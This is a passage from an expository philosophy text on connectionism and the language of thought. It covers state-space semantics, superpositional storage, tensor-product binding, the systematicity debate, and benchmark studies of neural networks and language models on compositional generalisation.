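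They trained five networks on each version, all with three hidden units between input and output. Networks trained on the same version developed very similar spaces, with correlations above 0.87. Between networks trained on different versions of the wavelength readings, of which there were three, the correlations were above 0.8. Correlations between these networks and the ones that saw only list numbers were somewhat lower.

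In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten developed nearly the same pattern of distances as other networks given the same kind of input, with an average correlation of 0.93. The networks were not simply copying their inputs, since the correlation between hidden activity and input was only about 0.2 to 0.3. But the correlation between networks trained on wavelengths and networks trained on list numbers was also only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason.

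In the experiments, networks with similar kinds of input agreed much more than networks with different kinds. The three versions of the wavelength readings already had fairly similar patterns of distances before training, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Only the list numbers were a really different kind of input, and agreement was weakest there. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which must have pushed their spaces towards the same five clusters. Still, the small example with three colours is enough to answer Fodor and Lepore's claim that spaces with different dimensions can't be compared at all.

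The idea has since become a standard tool. Neuroscientists who want to test a computer model against brain recordings don't know which unit corresponds to which neuron. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, dealt with this by comparing patterns of similarity instead. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues note that the method has led to contradictory findings about how closely artificial networks resemble primate vision, and argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism could be the cause. Straight-line distances can also mislead when representations lie along a curve, as some in language models do.

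### What distances leave out

Fodor and Lepore were unmoved and accused Churchland of confusing two kinds of space. In a neural space each axis is the activity of one neuron, while in a semantic space each axis is a property, such as the width of a nose. Laakso and Cottrell had compared neural spaces. Even if two people's brain states are similar in this way, showing that those states mean similar things takes a further argument.

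A network might, for example, represent cold, warm and hot by points that are 5, 10 and 5 apart, like the three colours. The correlation between its distances and the colour network's would be 1, even though it represents temperature. Distances alone can't even distinguish red from yellow, because both are 5 from the middle colour and 10 from each other. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each point with the item that produced it. But then a point stands for red because red things cause it, not because of where it lies.

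This strengthens an objection that Fodor and Lepore had already raised. They understood Churchland to say that causal links to the world give the axes their meaning. If a causal link is enough to make an axis mean redness, why isn't it enough to make some other representation mean dog? If it were enough, position in the space would not be needed to determine meaning.

Another of Fodor and Lepore's examples is less successful. Suppose my concept of a rock involves only hardness, colour and weight. Yours agrees on all three, but you also think rocks are more alive than turtles. Our concepts match on the axes we share but seem very different. This is a problem if comparing minds means finding the smaller space inside the larger one, which is how Fodor and Lepore read Churchland. Laakso and Cottrell's method uses every axis, so your odd belief would bring rocks closer to animals in your space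 and lower the correlation between our spaces. The method sets no threshold below which our concepts count as different, but Churchland could reply that there is no sharp line.

Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of meaning would be useful even if someone could measure it. Being near death in a coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Someone who wants a diamond may not want a stone that closely resembles one. A landscape with a tiger in it looks much like the same landscape without the tiger, but an animal needs to react to them differently. A network can do that, because its later layers can respond in opposite ways to two neighbouring points. Churchland's theory can therefore allow for sharp differences in behaviour, but only if it includes what the network does with a point as well as how close the point is to others.

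Shea treated clusters of points in a network's state space as the vehicles of meaning, but held that their content depends on the network's inputs and outputs and on how the clusters developed. On this view, state spaces describe the format of some representations, and these other factors explain what the representations are about. This gives up part of what Churchland wanted, but the dispute with Fodor over the language of thought is mainly about format.

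### Many facts in the same weights

So far the argument has been about patterns of activity. But beliefs also have to last when the person who holds them isn't thinking about them, and a network stores whatever lasts in its weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain networks, then people have no beliefs. They did not claim that memory does work this way, and they noted that a critic of neural networks such as Fodor could accept their argument and conclude that the networks are bad models of the mind.

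Ramsey and colleagues began with three ordinary assumptions about beliefs, which together they called propositional modularity. Beliefs have content. They are discrete, so a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. And a belief can cause other beliefs and actions on its own.

The third assumption matters most, and they illustrated it with Inspector Clouseau. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough for him to reach that conclusion. We assume that there is a fact about which one he used, and that he could have used only the belief about the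 hotel.

To show how a network differs, they built one with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was a sentence coded as 16 ones and zeros, the first eight for the subject and the last eight for the rest. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten truths, such as "fish have gills", and six falsehoods, such as "cats have fins", until its output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. It also correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

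The network's knowledge consists of 68 weights and five biases, which are numbers that shift the activity of its units up or down. The network uses many of these numbers to answer any question, and each number helps it answer many questions. Philosophers call this superpositional storage. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its representation of a particular fact on a particular occasion, because it has no separate representation of that fact. If Clouseau's memory were like this, the question of which belief he used would have no answer.

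They then trained a second network in the same way with one more truth, "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no single place stored the new fact. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks that start from different random weights usually finish with different weights even when they learn the same things. Teaching the new sentence to the first network and examining what changed would have been a better test.

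Ramsey and colleagues also concluded from the comparison that the countless networks that could store the fact that dogs have fur would share nothing describable in connectionist terms. Psychology, by contrast, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a group with something important in common. Laakso and Cottrell's results count against this conclusion, because their networks shared a pattern of distances despite having different weights and even different numbers of units. However, the pattern belongs to the whole set of colours, so it does not show that networks also share something specific to a single fact.

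### Where a belief might be

Several critics suggested that a network's beliefs are its patterns of activity. When the first network receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units have activities of 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and that point can serve as the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues answered that activity doesn't last as long as beliefs do. You have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, probably without thinking about it today. You also hold thousands of other beliefs at the same time, but a network has only one overall pattern of activity at any moment.

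The natural next step is to identify the lasting belief with a disposition to produce the pattern, much as sugar is soluble even when dry. This matches the distinction between a passing thought and a standing belief. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but denied that they are separate causes. The same weights underlie all of them, so one can't say that the disposition concerning the hotel was a cause and the one concerning the train was not.

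This answer may depend too much on their choice of network, which goes from question to verdict in a single step. A network with feedback connections could pass through a series of states. If it went through the pattern for "the hotel is closed" on its way to "the butler is lying", but never through the pattern for the train, there would be a good sense in which it used the belief about the hotel and not the one about the train. That would restore the difference for conscious, step-by-step reasoning, but not for beliefs that influence us without coming to mind.

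Other philosophers deny that common sense assumes anything about how the brain stores beliefs. Dispositionalists identify a belief with a readiness to act and react in certain ways, so on their view no discovery about weights could threaten the common-sense idea of belief. But their view doesn't easily account for Clouseau using one belief rather than the other, since he has both beliefs and the dispositions that go with them whichever one he used.

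The most direct reply is that the weights may contain separable facts that nobody has noticed. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, so that someone inspecting the memory would not see where the sentence was, yet that sentence can still be erased alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule out something similar in networks, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that this was likely.

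Simple arithmetic shows that sharing weights does not by itself make facts inseparable. Take a network with two input units and one output unit that reports a number of legs. The input for dogs is (1, 1) and the input for birds is (1, −1). Weights of (2, 2) give dogs 2 + 2 = 4 legs, and weights of (1, −1) give birds 1 + 1 = 2. Now add the two sets together to get weights of (3, 1):

- Dogs: 3 + 1 = 4
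- Birds: 3 − 1 = 2

Each weight helps store both facts. Subtracting (1, −1) from the weights removes the fact about birds, but the network still gives dogs four legs. The bird part also has no effect when the question is about dogs, since it contributes 1 − 1 = 0. So the two facts are stored in the same weights, but they act separately and can be removed separately.

This works because the inputs for dogs and birds are at right angles to each other. In the network that Ramsey and colleagues built, the codes for dogs and cats overlap, so changing what it has learned about dogs will tend to affect its answers about cats. The overlap also helped the network generalise correctly to "cats have legs". Facts therefore tend to be harder to separate in a network that generalises by similarity, though how much harder depends on the network. Researchers who try to edit single facts in language models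 are testing this on a far larger scale.

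## Structure carried by vectors

Churchland explained single concepts better than how they combine, and Fodor thought that any good account of combination would bring back sentences in the head. Some theorists reject the choice between these two views and hold that a thought can be a pattern of activity spread over many units and still have parts that can be rearranged.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed the best-known proposal of this kind in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. At the time, most networks that handled structure used a separate pool of units for each role. NETtalk had seven pools, one for the letter to be pronounced and one for each of the three letters on either side. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky pointed out that such pools are registers, like the slots in a computer's memory. He wanted to represent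 both a letter and its position as distributed patterns, but registers allow this only for the letter.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

His method has three steps.

1. Assign a vector to each filler and each role. Here cats will be (1,2) and dogs (3,1), as before. The subject role will be (1,0) and the object role (1,1).
2. Bind each filler f to its role r by multiplying every number in f by every number in r. The resulting grid of numbers, or matrix, is their tensor product, written f ⊗ r.
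3. Add the matrices for all the filler-role pairs: f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For cats as subject, the top row of the matrix is (1 × 1, 1 × 0) = (1, 0) and the bottom row is (2 × 1, 2 × 0) = (2, 0). The table gives the rows of every matrix, again leaving out the verb.

| Sentence | Subject's matrix | Object's matrix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1,0), (2,0) | (3,3), (1,1) | (4,3), (3,1) |
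| Dogs chase cats | (3,0), (1,0) | (1,1), (2,2) | (4,1), (3,2) |

Adding the noun vectors gave both sentences (4,3), but their matrices differ. A network can represent either matrix with four binding units, one for each pair of filler and role units.

Recovering a filler is called unbinding. The network multiplies each row by another vector, number by number, and adds up the results. For "cats chase dogs", the vector (1,−1) gives 4 − 3 = 1 from the top row and 3 − 1 = 2 from the bottom row, so the subject is (1,2), or cats. The vector (0,1) gives the object, (3,1), or dogs. Applied to the reversed sentence, the same two vectors give dogs as the subject and cats as the object.

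This works because the dot product of (1,−1) with the subject role is 1 + 0 = 1, while its dot product with the object role is 1 − 1 = 0. The subject is therefore recovered unchanged and the object cancels out, whatever nouns they are.

Each binding unit stands for a combination of one filler unit and one role unit, so individual units still form a conjunctive code. But the network forms every combination by the same multiplication, and the same unbinding vector recovers even a noun that has never been a subject before. The representation therefore has role-filler independence and explains systematicity in much the way the classical theory does.

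### When the parts come back exactly

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With two role units there can be only two such vectors, so a third would require another unit. Suppose we kept two units and added a verb role with the vector (2,1). That is the sum of (1,0) and (1,1), so making "chase" the verb would produce the same matrix as making it both subject and object.

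Finding the unbinding vectors requires information about all the roles at once. A simpler procedure uses the role's own vector, but this is accurate only if the roles are at right angles to each other, and ours are not. Using (1,1) to ask for the object of "cats chase dogs" gives (7,4), which is dogs twice and cats once. In general, the filler of role j intrudes on the answer for role i, relative to the correct filler, with weight

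(rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding. Here the weight is 1/2. So the errors are predictable, and the more alike two roles are, the more their fillers get mixed up. McCoy and colleagues note that in practice unbinding can still be highly accurate when the roles are not independent.

A more serious limit appears when one set of units has to hold several facts. Whatever vectors are chosen, adding the matrices for "cats chase dogs" and "birds chase worms" gives the same total as adding those for "cats chase worms" and "birds chase dogs", because both totals contain the same four bindings. Smolensky discussed the same problem with pairs of letters. One remedy he considered is to use more specific roles, such as "subject of a sentence about dogs", but this makes roles and fillers less independent. Another remedy is to bind each whole sentence to its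 own label, which takes more units.

### Nesting and compression

The main practical drawback is size. If fillers have n units and roles have m, a simple sentence needs n × m binding units. In "mice know that cats chase dogs", the matrix for the inner sentence becomes the filler of another role, so the network needs n × m × m units. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, a simple sentence takes 1,000 units, one embedded sentence takes 10,000 and two take 100,000. Eight embeddings, fewer than "The House That Jack Built" contains, would take 100 billion units, more than the number of neurons in a human brain.

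Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, avoid this growth by compressing the matrix. The filler and role vectors have the same length, and the network adds up the entries of their tensor product along diagonals to get a vector of that length. Our example has two diagonals, so "cats chase dogs" becomes (4 + 1, 3 + 3) = (5, 6), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (4 + 2, 1 + 3) = (6, 4).

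The two sentences are still different, but other pairs of nouns would also give (5,6), because two numbers can't determine the four that make up a pair. Working systems therefore use vectors of hundreds or thousands of random numbers. Unbinding then returns the right filler plus noise, and a separate "clean-up" memory finds the known item closest to the result. The noise grows with the number of bindings and shrinks as the vectors get longer. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, a tensor product has a million entries while its compressed version has 1,000, and the vector for a nested sentence is no longer than the vector for a simple one, but the system can reliably recover only items that are already in the clean-up memory. Gayler groups this method with several similar ones as "vector symbolic architectures" and traces them all back to Smolensky's tensor products.

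### Whether the parts are really there

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991; first published 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin replied that Smolensky had not escaped the dilemma. Their argument depends on what makes one representation part of another. They defined a classical constituent as a part that occurs whenever the whole occurs. For example, nobody can write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jack".

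Tensor products fail this test. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" has the columns (4,3) and (3,1), and the pattern for cats, (1,2), appears nowhere in it. The pattern for dogs, (3,1), appears as the second column, but only because the subject role happens to have a zero there.

1. A process can respond only to what is actually there.
2. In a tensor product, the whole can occur when its parts do not.
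3. So the parts have no effects and can't explain why thought is systematic.
4. If the network first unbinds the parts and then works on them, the parts do occur, but the network is now just implementing a classical system.

They also objected that a vector has no unique set of parts, since indefinitely many pairs of matrices add up to the matrix (4,3), (3,1). Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answered that a classical machine has the same problem, because it must be built to divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". His answer seems right, since only one pair of nouns fits the matrix once the role vectors are fixed and independent. The way the rest of the network writes and reads the matrix fixes those vectors.

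The main argument is harder to answer, but its third step doesn't follow. Suppose we change the object role from (1,1) to (0,1). The matrix for "cats chase dogs" then has the rows (1,3) and (2,1), and its columns are the vectors for cats and dogs. Each noun now has its own register, so Fodor and McLaughlin would have to agree that both are present. Yet the original matrix differs from this one only in having the second column added to the first.

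Smolensky pointed out that if each unit's activity is just a weighted sum of its inputs, networks using two codes related in this way will behave equivalently, apart from a few qualifications. It is then hard to believe that the part that represents cats can have effects in one network and not in the other. The equivalence fails in most networks, because their units do more than add. Whether a part has effects in such a network depends on what the later layers do, and checking whether the part's pattern is visible in the units can't settle that.

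### Recoverable parts

The philosopher Tim van Gelder fully set out a distinction between two kinds of compositionality in 1990, building on his paper *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989). In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts unaltered, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for making the whole from the parts and for getting the parts back.

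Numbers give a simple example of the second kind. Let cats be 3 and dogs be 1, and encode each sentence as 2 to the power of its subject's number times 3 to the power of its object's number. "Cats chase dogs" is 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and "dogs chase cats" is 2¹ × 3³ = 54. Neither 3 nor 1 appears in "24", but anyone can recover both by counting how many times 24 can be divided evenly by 2 and by 3.

Van Gelder's distinction shows that a representation can have a definite structure without containing its parts in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense, but it doesn't show that the structure affects processing. A machine would probably have to factor 24 to draw a conclusion from it, and factoring would produce the parts again, as Fodor and McLaughlin's fourth step predicts. Information that is recoverable from a representation can also go unused, which is the same problem that arises with probes.

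### Working on the whole at once

The reply still needs a process that responds to the parts without extracting them. Tensor products make this possible in principle. If the roles are changed again, to (2,1) for the subject and (1,2) for the object, "cats chase dogs" has the rows (5,7) and (5,4). Swapping the two columns gives (7,5) and (4,5), which is the matrix for "dogs chase cats". The same swap works for any two nouns. Neither column, (5,5) or (7,4), is the vector for cats or dogs, so the swap reverses the roles without extracting either noun.

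Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, describes a 1990 experiment in which networks learned something similar. He first trained a type of network, invented by Jordan Pollack, that learns to compress three items into one. Each item is a pattern over 13 units. The network passes all 39 numbers through a middle layer of 13 units and learns to reproduce them at the output, so the 13 numbers in the middle layer encode all three items. Since this code is as long as a single item, it can serve as an item in a larger structure. To encode "Michael is loved by John", the network first encodes "by John" and then takes the result back in as an item.

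With five options for each name and verb, there were 125 active sentences like "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones. Chalmers trained a second network, with three layers of 13 units, on 75 pairs to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive. He then gave it the codes for the other 50 active sentences and had the first network decode the results. All 50 were correct, as were all 50 in the opposite direction, from passive to active.

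A network that had simply memorised the 75 pairs should have done no better than chance on the rest. The design never turned the code back into words before transforming it, and the middle layer was too small to hold three words side by side in their original 13-unit form. A critic could still look for the words in that layer in some other form, but unless they are found there, the result is a clear counterexample to the claim that structure can guide a process only if the parts are written out separately.

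The result is narrow, though. All the sentences had nearly the same form, and because 75 of 125 were chosen at random for training, every name almost certainly appeared in every position during training. The first network had also been trained on all 250 sentences, including those later used as tests. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that Chalmers found this network generalised poorly when trained on only a sample. The paper attributes this to the patterns he chose for the words, not the type of network, and reports 100% generalisation on his sentences with better patterns. Chalmers did not offer the experiment as a model of how people learn, since nobody needs to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

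### Possible and necessary

Fodor and McLaughlin had anticipated such a demonstration and thought it missed the point. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they wanted to know why systematicity should be a law of thought. They argued that someone could just as easily wire the same kind of network so that it could think that John loves Mary only if it could also think of the last of the Mohicans.

Guarini answered that critics had described networks too broadly. Connectionism in general may be neutral about systematicity, but a network that builds tensor products from a stock of fillers and roles is not. Chalmers replied that a brain wired differently might not be systematic either. He thought the relevant question was whether the same brain would still become systematic if it grew up in different circumstances. A full explanation would identify the property that makes a network systematic and show that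 normal development reliably produces it. He thought connectionists had done only the first.

These replies put the two sides on a more equal footing, since a tensor-product network needs an assumption about its roles much as Aizawa's classical system needs one about its grammar. But they don't explain why a network that learns a systematic solution learns that solution rather than another.

### Implementation, elimination and approximation

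Even if vectors can carry structure, the status of the symbols is still unclear. One view, which Chalmers rejects, is that the networks merely implement a classical system. Guarini sets a strict standard for implementation, requiring the classical account to be a complete and precise algorithm for what the system does. By this standard, a network that confuses fillers because their roles are similar doesn't implement an ordinary symbolic program for the same task, because the program would not produce that confusion.

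Aydede's *Language of Thought* returns to Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a classical system, in which representations have a syntax that fixes their meaning and processes respond to that syntax. The definition doesn't require the parts of a representation to occur whenever the whole does. So if Smolensky's and Chalmers's networks meet it, they have a language of thought, and Fodor and McLaughlin were wrong to demand more. Eric Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* likewise counts the supposed counterexamples as new models of a language of thought. Aydede is persuasive about what the hypothesis should mean, but his point gives little support to the view that psychologists can ignore the network, because two systems can both have a language of thought and still differ in how they think, which tasks are hard for them and which mistakes they make.

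Chalmers adds that compositionality is only one aspect of the mind. He imagines two behaviourists telling the first cognitive psychologists that, because conditioning is real, any cognitive theory must either ignore it or merely implement behaviourism. The mistake is to treat one phenomenon as the whole subject. Even if networks handled compositional thought exactly as Fodor described, they might still explain perception, memory and judgments of similarity in ways that don't depend on his theory.

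Eliminativists go further and say that psychology can do without inner symbols. On their view, talk of grammatical subjects and objects describes the sentences people say, while inside people there is only activity and weights. Smolensky thought this rejected too much, because even if a network learned by itself to represent sentences, someone would still have to explain how, and he doubted that they could without the linguist's description of what it had learned.

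Smolensky's view, known as limitivism, is that symbolic theories are approximately true and become more accurate under certain conditions. Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics in a similar way. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) described networks as trying to satisfy many soft constraints at once, each of which pushes the activity in some direction but doesn't strictly require anything. When a problem is clear and the network has enough time to settle, its answers may be exactly those that strict rules would give. When it has too little time or the constraints conflict, its answers depart from the rules.

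Fodor (1997) renewed his criticism in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, after Smolensky had said that the problem of compositionality was solved in principle. In Smolensky's solution, the vectors encode the tree diagrams that classical theorists use to describe sentences. This raises the dilemma again. If the trees explain why thought is systematic, the explanation sounds classical, and if they don't, it is unclear what does. A limitivist can reply that the trees explain the regularities, while the network explains both why the trees work and where they fail. That reply is good only if the network predicts failures that the trees do not.

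### The argument from neural hardware

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher of computation Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes two versions of the language-of-thought hypothesis. Both say that some representations are language-like and that the brain processes them by computation. In the classical version, the representations and computations are digital, as in an ordinary computer, while in the nonclassical version they are not.

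Piccinini then argues by elimination. Any language of thought (LoT) needs hardware that can process it, which in animals is the nervous system. A classical LoT needs digital hardware, and he thinks neuroscientists already know enough to say that neurons don't work digitally. In 2013, he and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued that the important features of neural signals are usually the rate and timing of spikes, which vary continuously and don't form strings of digits. But people have thoughts that support language and depend on it, so at least some of their representations must share some of its structure. That leaves a nonclassical LoT with a fairly narrow scope. He finds no good evidence of an LoT in insects, for instance, though Gallistel does.

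Fodor's defenders have usually dismissed evidence about neurons as concerning only implementation. Piccinini replies that an algorithm can run only on a suitable architecture, such as a processor with a memory it can read and write, and that the architecture depends on the hardware. He concludes that facts about neurons can rule out theories about thinking.

That principle is fair, but Piccinini's elimination is less secure than he suggests. The voltages in a computer chip also vary continuously, but they count as digits because the rest of the chip treats all voltages within a certain range alike. A population of neurons with feedback connections could do something similar by settling into one of a few stable patterns, even if no single neuron is digital. Gallistel, who expects to find the symbols in molecules, would also deny that the search has covered the right hardware. Piccinini does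 not offer a detailed model of a nonclassical LoT, so for now the term mainly describes whatever remains after the elimination. One candidate for a nonclassical LoT is a tensor-product network whose activities vary continuously.

### Evidence that could decide between them

The four views make the same predictions in many ordinary cases, because a good approximation to a symbol system behaves like one most of the time, so mistakes are more informative. If a network strictly implements a symbol system, replacing one noun with another in the same role should leave the rest of the process unchanged, however similar or different their vectors are. Limitivists expect graded errors, with more confusion between similar roles and less as the network gets more units or more time. But unless they say in advance how large the errors should be, limitivism can fit almost any result, because they can count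 any success as the limit and any failure as a deviation from it. The formula for intrusion helps because it gives a number for the expected size of the errors.

Human errors alone won't settle the matter, because a classical system with a noisy memory might also confuse similar items. Researchers need to change the representation directly as well. If the same edit can replace the filler of one role in many sentences, and the system then behaves as though each sentence had contained the new filler, eliminativists will find it hard to call the roles and fillers a mere description. If such edits work no better than arbitrary changes of the same size, the eliminativists have a strong case. McCoy and colleagues have made edits of this kind in trained language models.

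Piccinini's claim needs a different test, because tensor products could in principle run on either kind of hardware. Experimenters would have to make small changes to the activity of neurons that represent some item. If everything downstream stays the same until the activity crosses a threshold and then switches to another item, the code is digital in the relevant sense, however irregular the spikes. If the animal's inferences shift gradually with the activity, Piccinini is right about that part of the brain.

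## Whether systematic behaviour requires built-in structure

Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could be systematic, but they thought only a classical architecture explained why minds always are. Their opponents think an ordinary network can learn the structure it needs. One way to check this is to train a network on part of a small artificial language, where the experimenter controls exactly what it sees, and then test it on the rest.

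### Early failures

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested recurrent networks on SCAN, a language of 13 words and 20,910 commands. The networks read each command one word at a time and then produced a series of actions one at a time. The correct output for "jump left" was a left turn followed by a jump, and for "jump thrice" it was three jumps.

When Lake and Baroni picked the training commands at random, the best network trained on 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right, and a network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% right.

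The networks did badly when the gaps in their training were systematic. In one test, the training data had "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command, but "jump" only by itself. Anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", yet the best network got 1.2% of the compound commands with "jump" right. In another test, networks trained on commands that needed no more than 22 actions got at most 20.8% right on commands that needed 24 or more.

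When "turn left" replaced "jump", the best score was 90.3%. The networks had seen that action many times in other commands, since "walk left" means turning left and then walking. Even so, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left".

In the state space of one of these networks, "run" lay in much the same direction as "look" and "walk", but nothing lay near "jump". If a network generalises by closeness, as in Churchland's theory, this one had no nearby word from which to generalise to "jump". When Lake and Baroni added 32 compound commands with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 88.4%. So the network could learn the pattern, but it needed many examples where a person would probably need only one.

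Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a test closer to English, in which networks had to translate sentences into logical formulas. The 24,155 training examples left out 21 kinds of combination that appeared in the test. For example, "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test. Kim and Linzen tried two kinds of recurrent network and a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. All of them scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on the combinations left out of training. They did best with a new word in a familiar structure and failed almost completely on new structures. After training on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", they could not handle "The cake on the table burned".

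Both tests had flaws. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, showed that SCAN does not always test the kind of generalisation it was designed for, and that models that do well on SCAN may do poorly when they have to turn the actions back into commands. *ReCOGS* (2023) traced much of the models' failure on COGS to incidental details of the notation. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that the same models do much better on new structures when those details are changed without changing what the formulas mean.

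### Practice at being systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, said that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used a standard transformer with no symbolic machinery and changed only the training, which consisted of 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language. In every episode the network received some examples and had to interpret new instructions in the same language. Words changed their meanings from one episode to the next, so memorising those meanings was useless. The network could instead carry over the skill of working out meanings from examples and combining them, and learning such a skill is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

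They then gave a new language to the network and to 25 adults. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" meant repeating the previous circle three times, and "kiki" meant swapping what came before it with what came after, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle followed by a red one. After 14 examples, the adults got 80.7% of the new instructions right and the network 82.4%. When the network always gave its most probable answer, its best version made no mistakes.

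The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had put errors of these kinds into its training at roughly the human rate, so its accuracy is the more important result. With similar training, networks also got more than 99% right on the "jump" test and on the parts of COGS that involve new words, but they got nothing right on SCAN's longer sequences or on COGS's new sentence structures.

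Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, retested the trained network. They found that, ignoring which word meant what, 179 of the 200 test languages used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The network may therefore have recognised many of the combinations rather than worked them out. On the three hardest languages, it got only 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right. In the worst case, it kept confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

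Lake and Baroni reported that their network had some success with rules absent from its training. But Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that the network performed poorly on rules even slightly different from those in its training. They also note that the adults had no comparable practice before the experiment. Lake and Baroni themselves say that no child learns by working through thousands of invented grammars. Their study shows that training can make a network without built-in symbols far more systematic, but only over a narrow range and through training unlike human learning.

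### Language models

These tests are hard to apply to the large language models of 2025 and 2026. SCAN and COGS work because the experimenter knows what was left out of the network's training, such as "jump" in a compound command. As Vegner and colleagues point out, outsiders do not know what is in a large model's training data. Both tests have been public for years, so a model may well have been trained on them, and a perfect score would not show that it could do the same with a word it had never seen.

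Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, ran a related test using ordinary knowledge. For example, a model is given a book's title and must give the year its author was born. They took the cases where a model could name the author and could give the author's birth year, and counted how often it still failed to get from the title to the year. Over four tasks of this kind, GPT-4o failed in 49% of such cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 41%. Models that could reason in writing before they answered failed less often, o4-mini in 18% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 31%. The improvement suggests that some of the failures came from having to take two steps at once, rather than from an inability to combine the parts of a thought. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures are a poor guide to what models can do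 now.

The "wudsy" task, on which symbolic models had matched adults' learning well, provides a better comparison with people. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested language models on the same 112 rules, describing the objects in words.

In the first experiment, ten models learned the rules from examples without special training. By the last quarter of the examples, Gemma-7b, a fairly small model from Google, labelled 84.0% of the objects correctly, compared with 83.5% for people.

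In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to state the rule it was using. For rules built from "and", "or" and "not", its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the symbolic model. GPT-4 did worse with rules that need words like "some" or "all", and never stated any of them correctly. When the rule was "same color as another object", it proposed "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))".

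In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues adjusted about 2% of Gemma's parameters to match people's answers on one set of examples, then used the adjusted model to predict their answers on another set. It accounted for 84.8% of the variation in those answers, significantly more than the symbolic model. A version adjusted to give correct answers learned the rules better but accounted for only 57.6%, so the first version's close fit did not come simply from being good at the task.

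The fourth experiment left 20 rules out of the adjustment, and the model predicted people's answers to them just as well. However, the adjustment helped little or not at all with rules about the majority or minority color, which needed a concept that none of the other rules contained.

The symbolic model was also fitted to human data, but Gemma has far more adjustable parameters and had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing. Its better fit is therefore not enough to show that people think as Gemma does. It does remove one reason for preferring the symbolic model, which was that nothing else fitted people's learning nearly so well. Loo and colleagues think it unlikely that Gemma merely implements the symbolic model, since the two behave differently, but they leave open whether both use the same logical concepts and differ only in how they search for a rule. They also suggest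 that some language models may meet one of the criteria for having a language of thought.

### Good behaviour without structure

Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, a pattern of success on tasks, from representational systematicity, a property of the internal states that produce the behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, while SCAN, COGS and the comparison with adults measure behaviour.

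Goodale and Mascarenhas give a simple example of how behaviour can be systematic without structured representations. Suppose a language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store them as a list of four unrelated items and never make a mistake. But its representations would have no parts, and the list would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and not, say, three.

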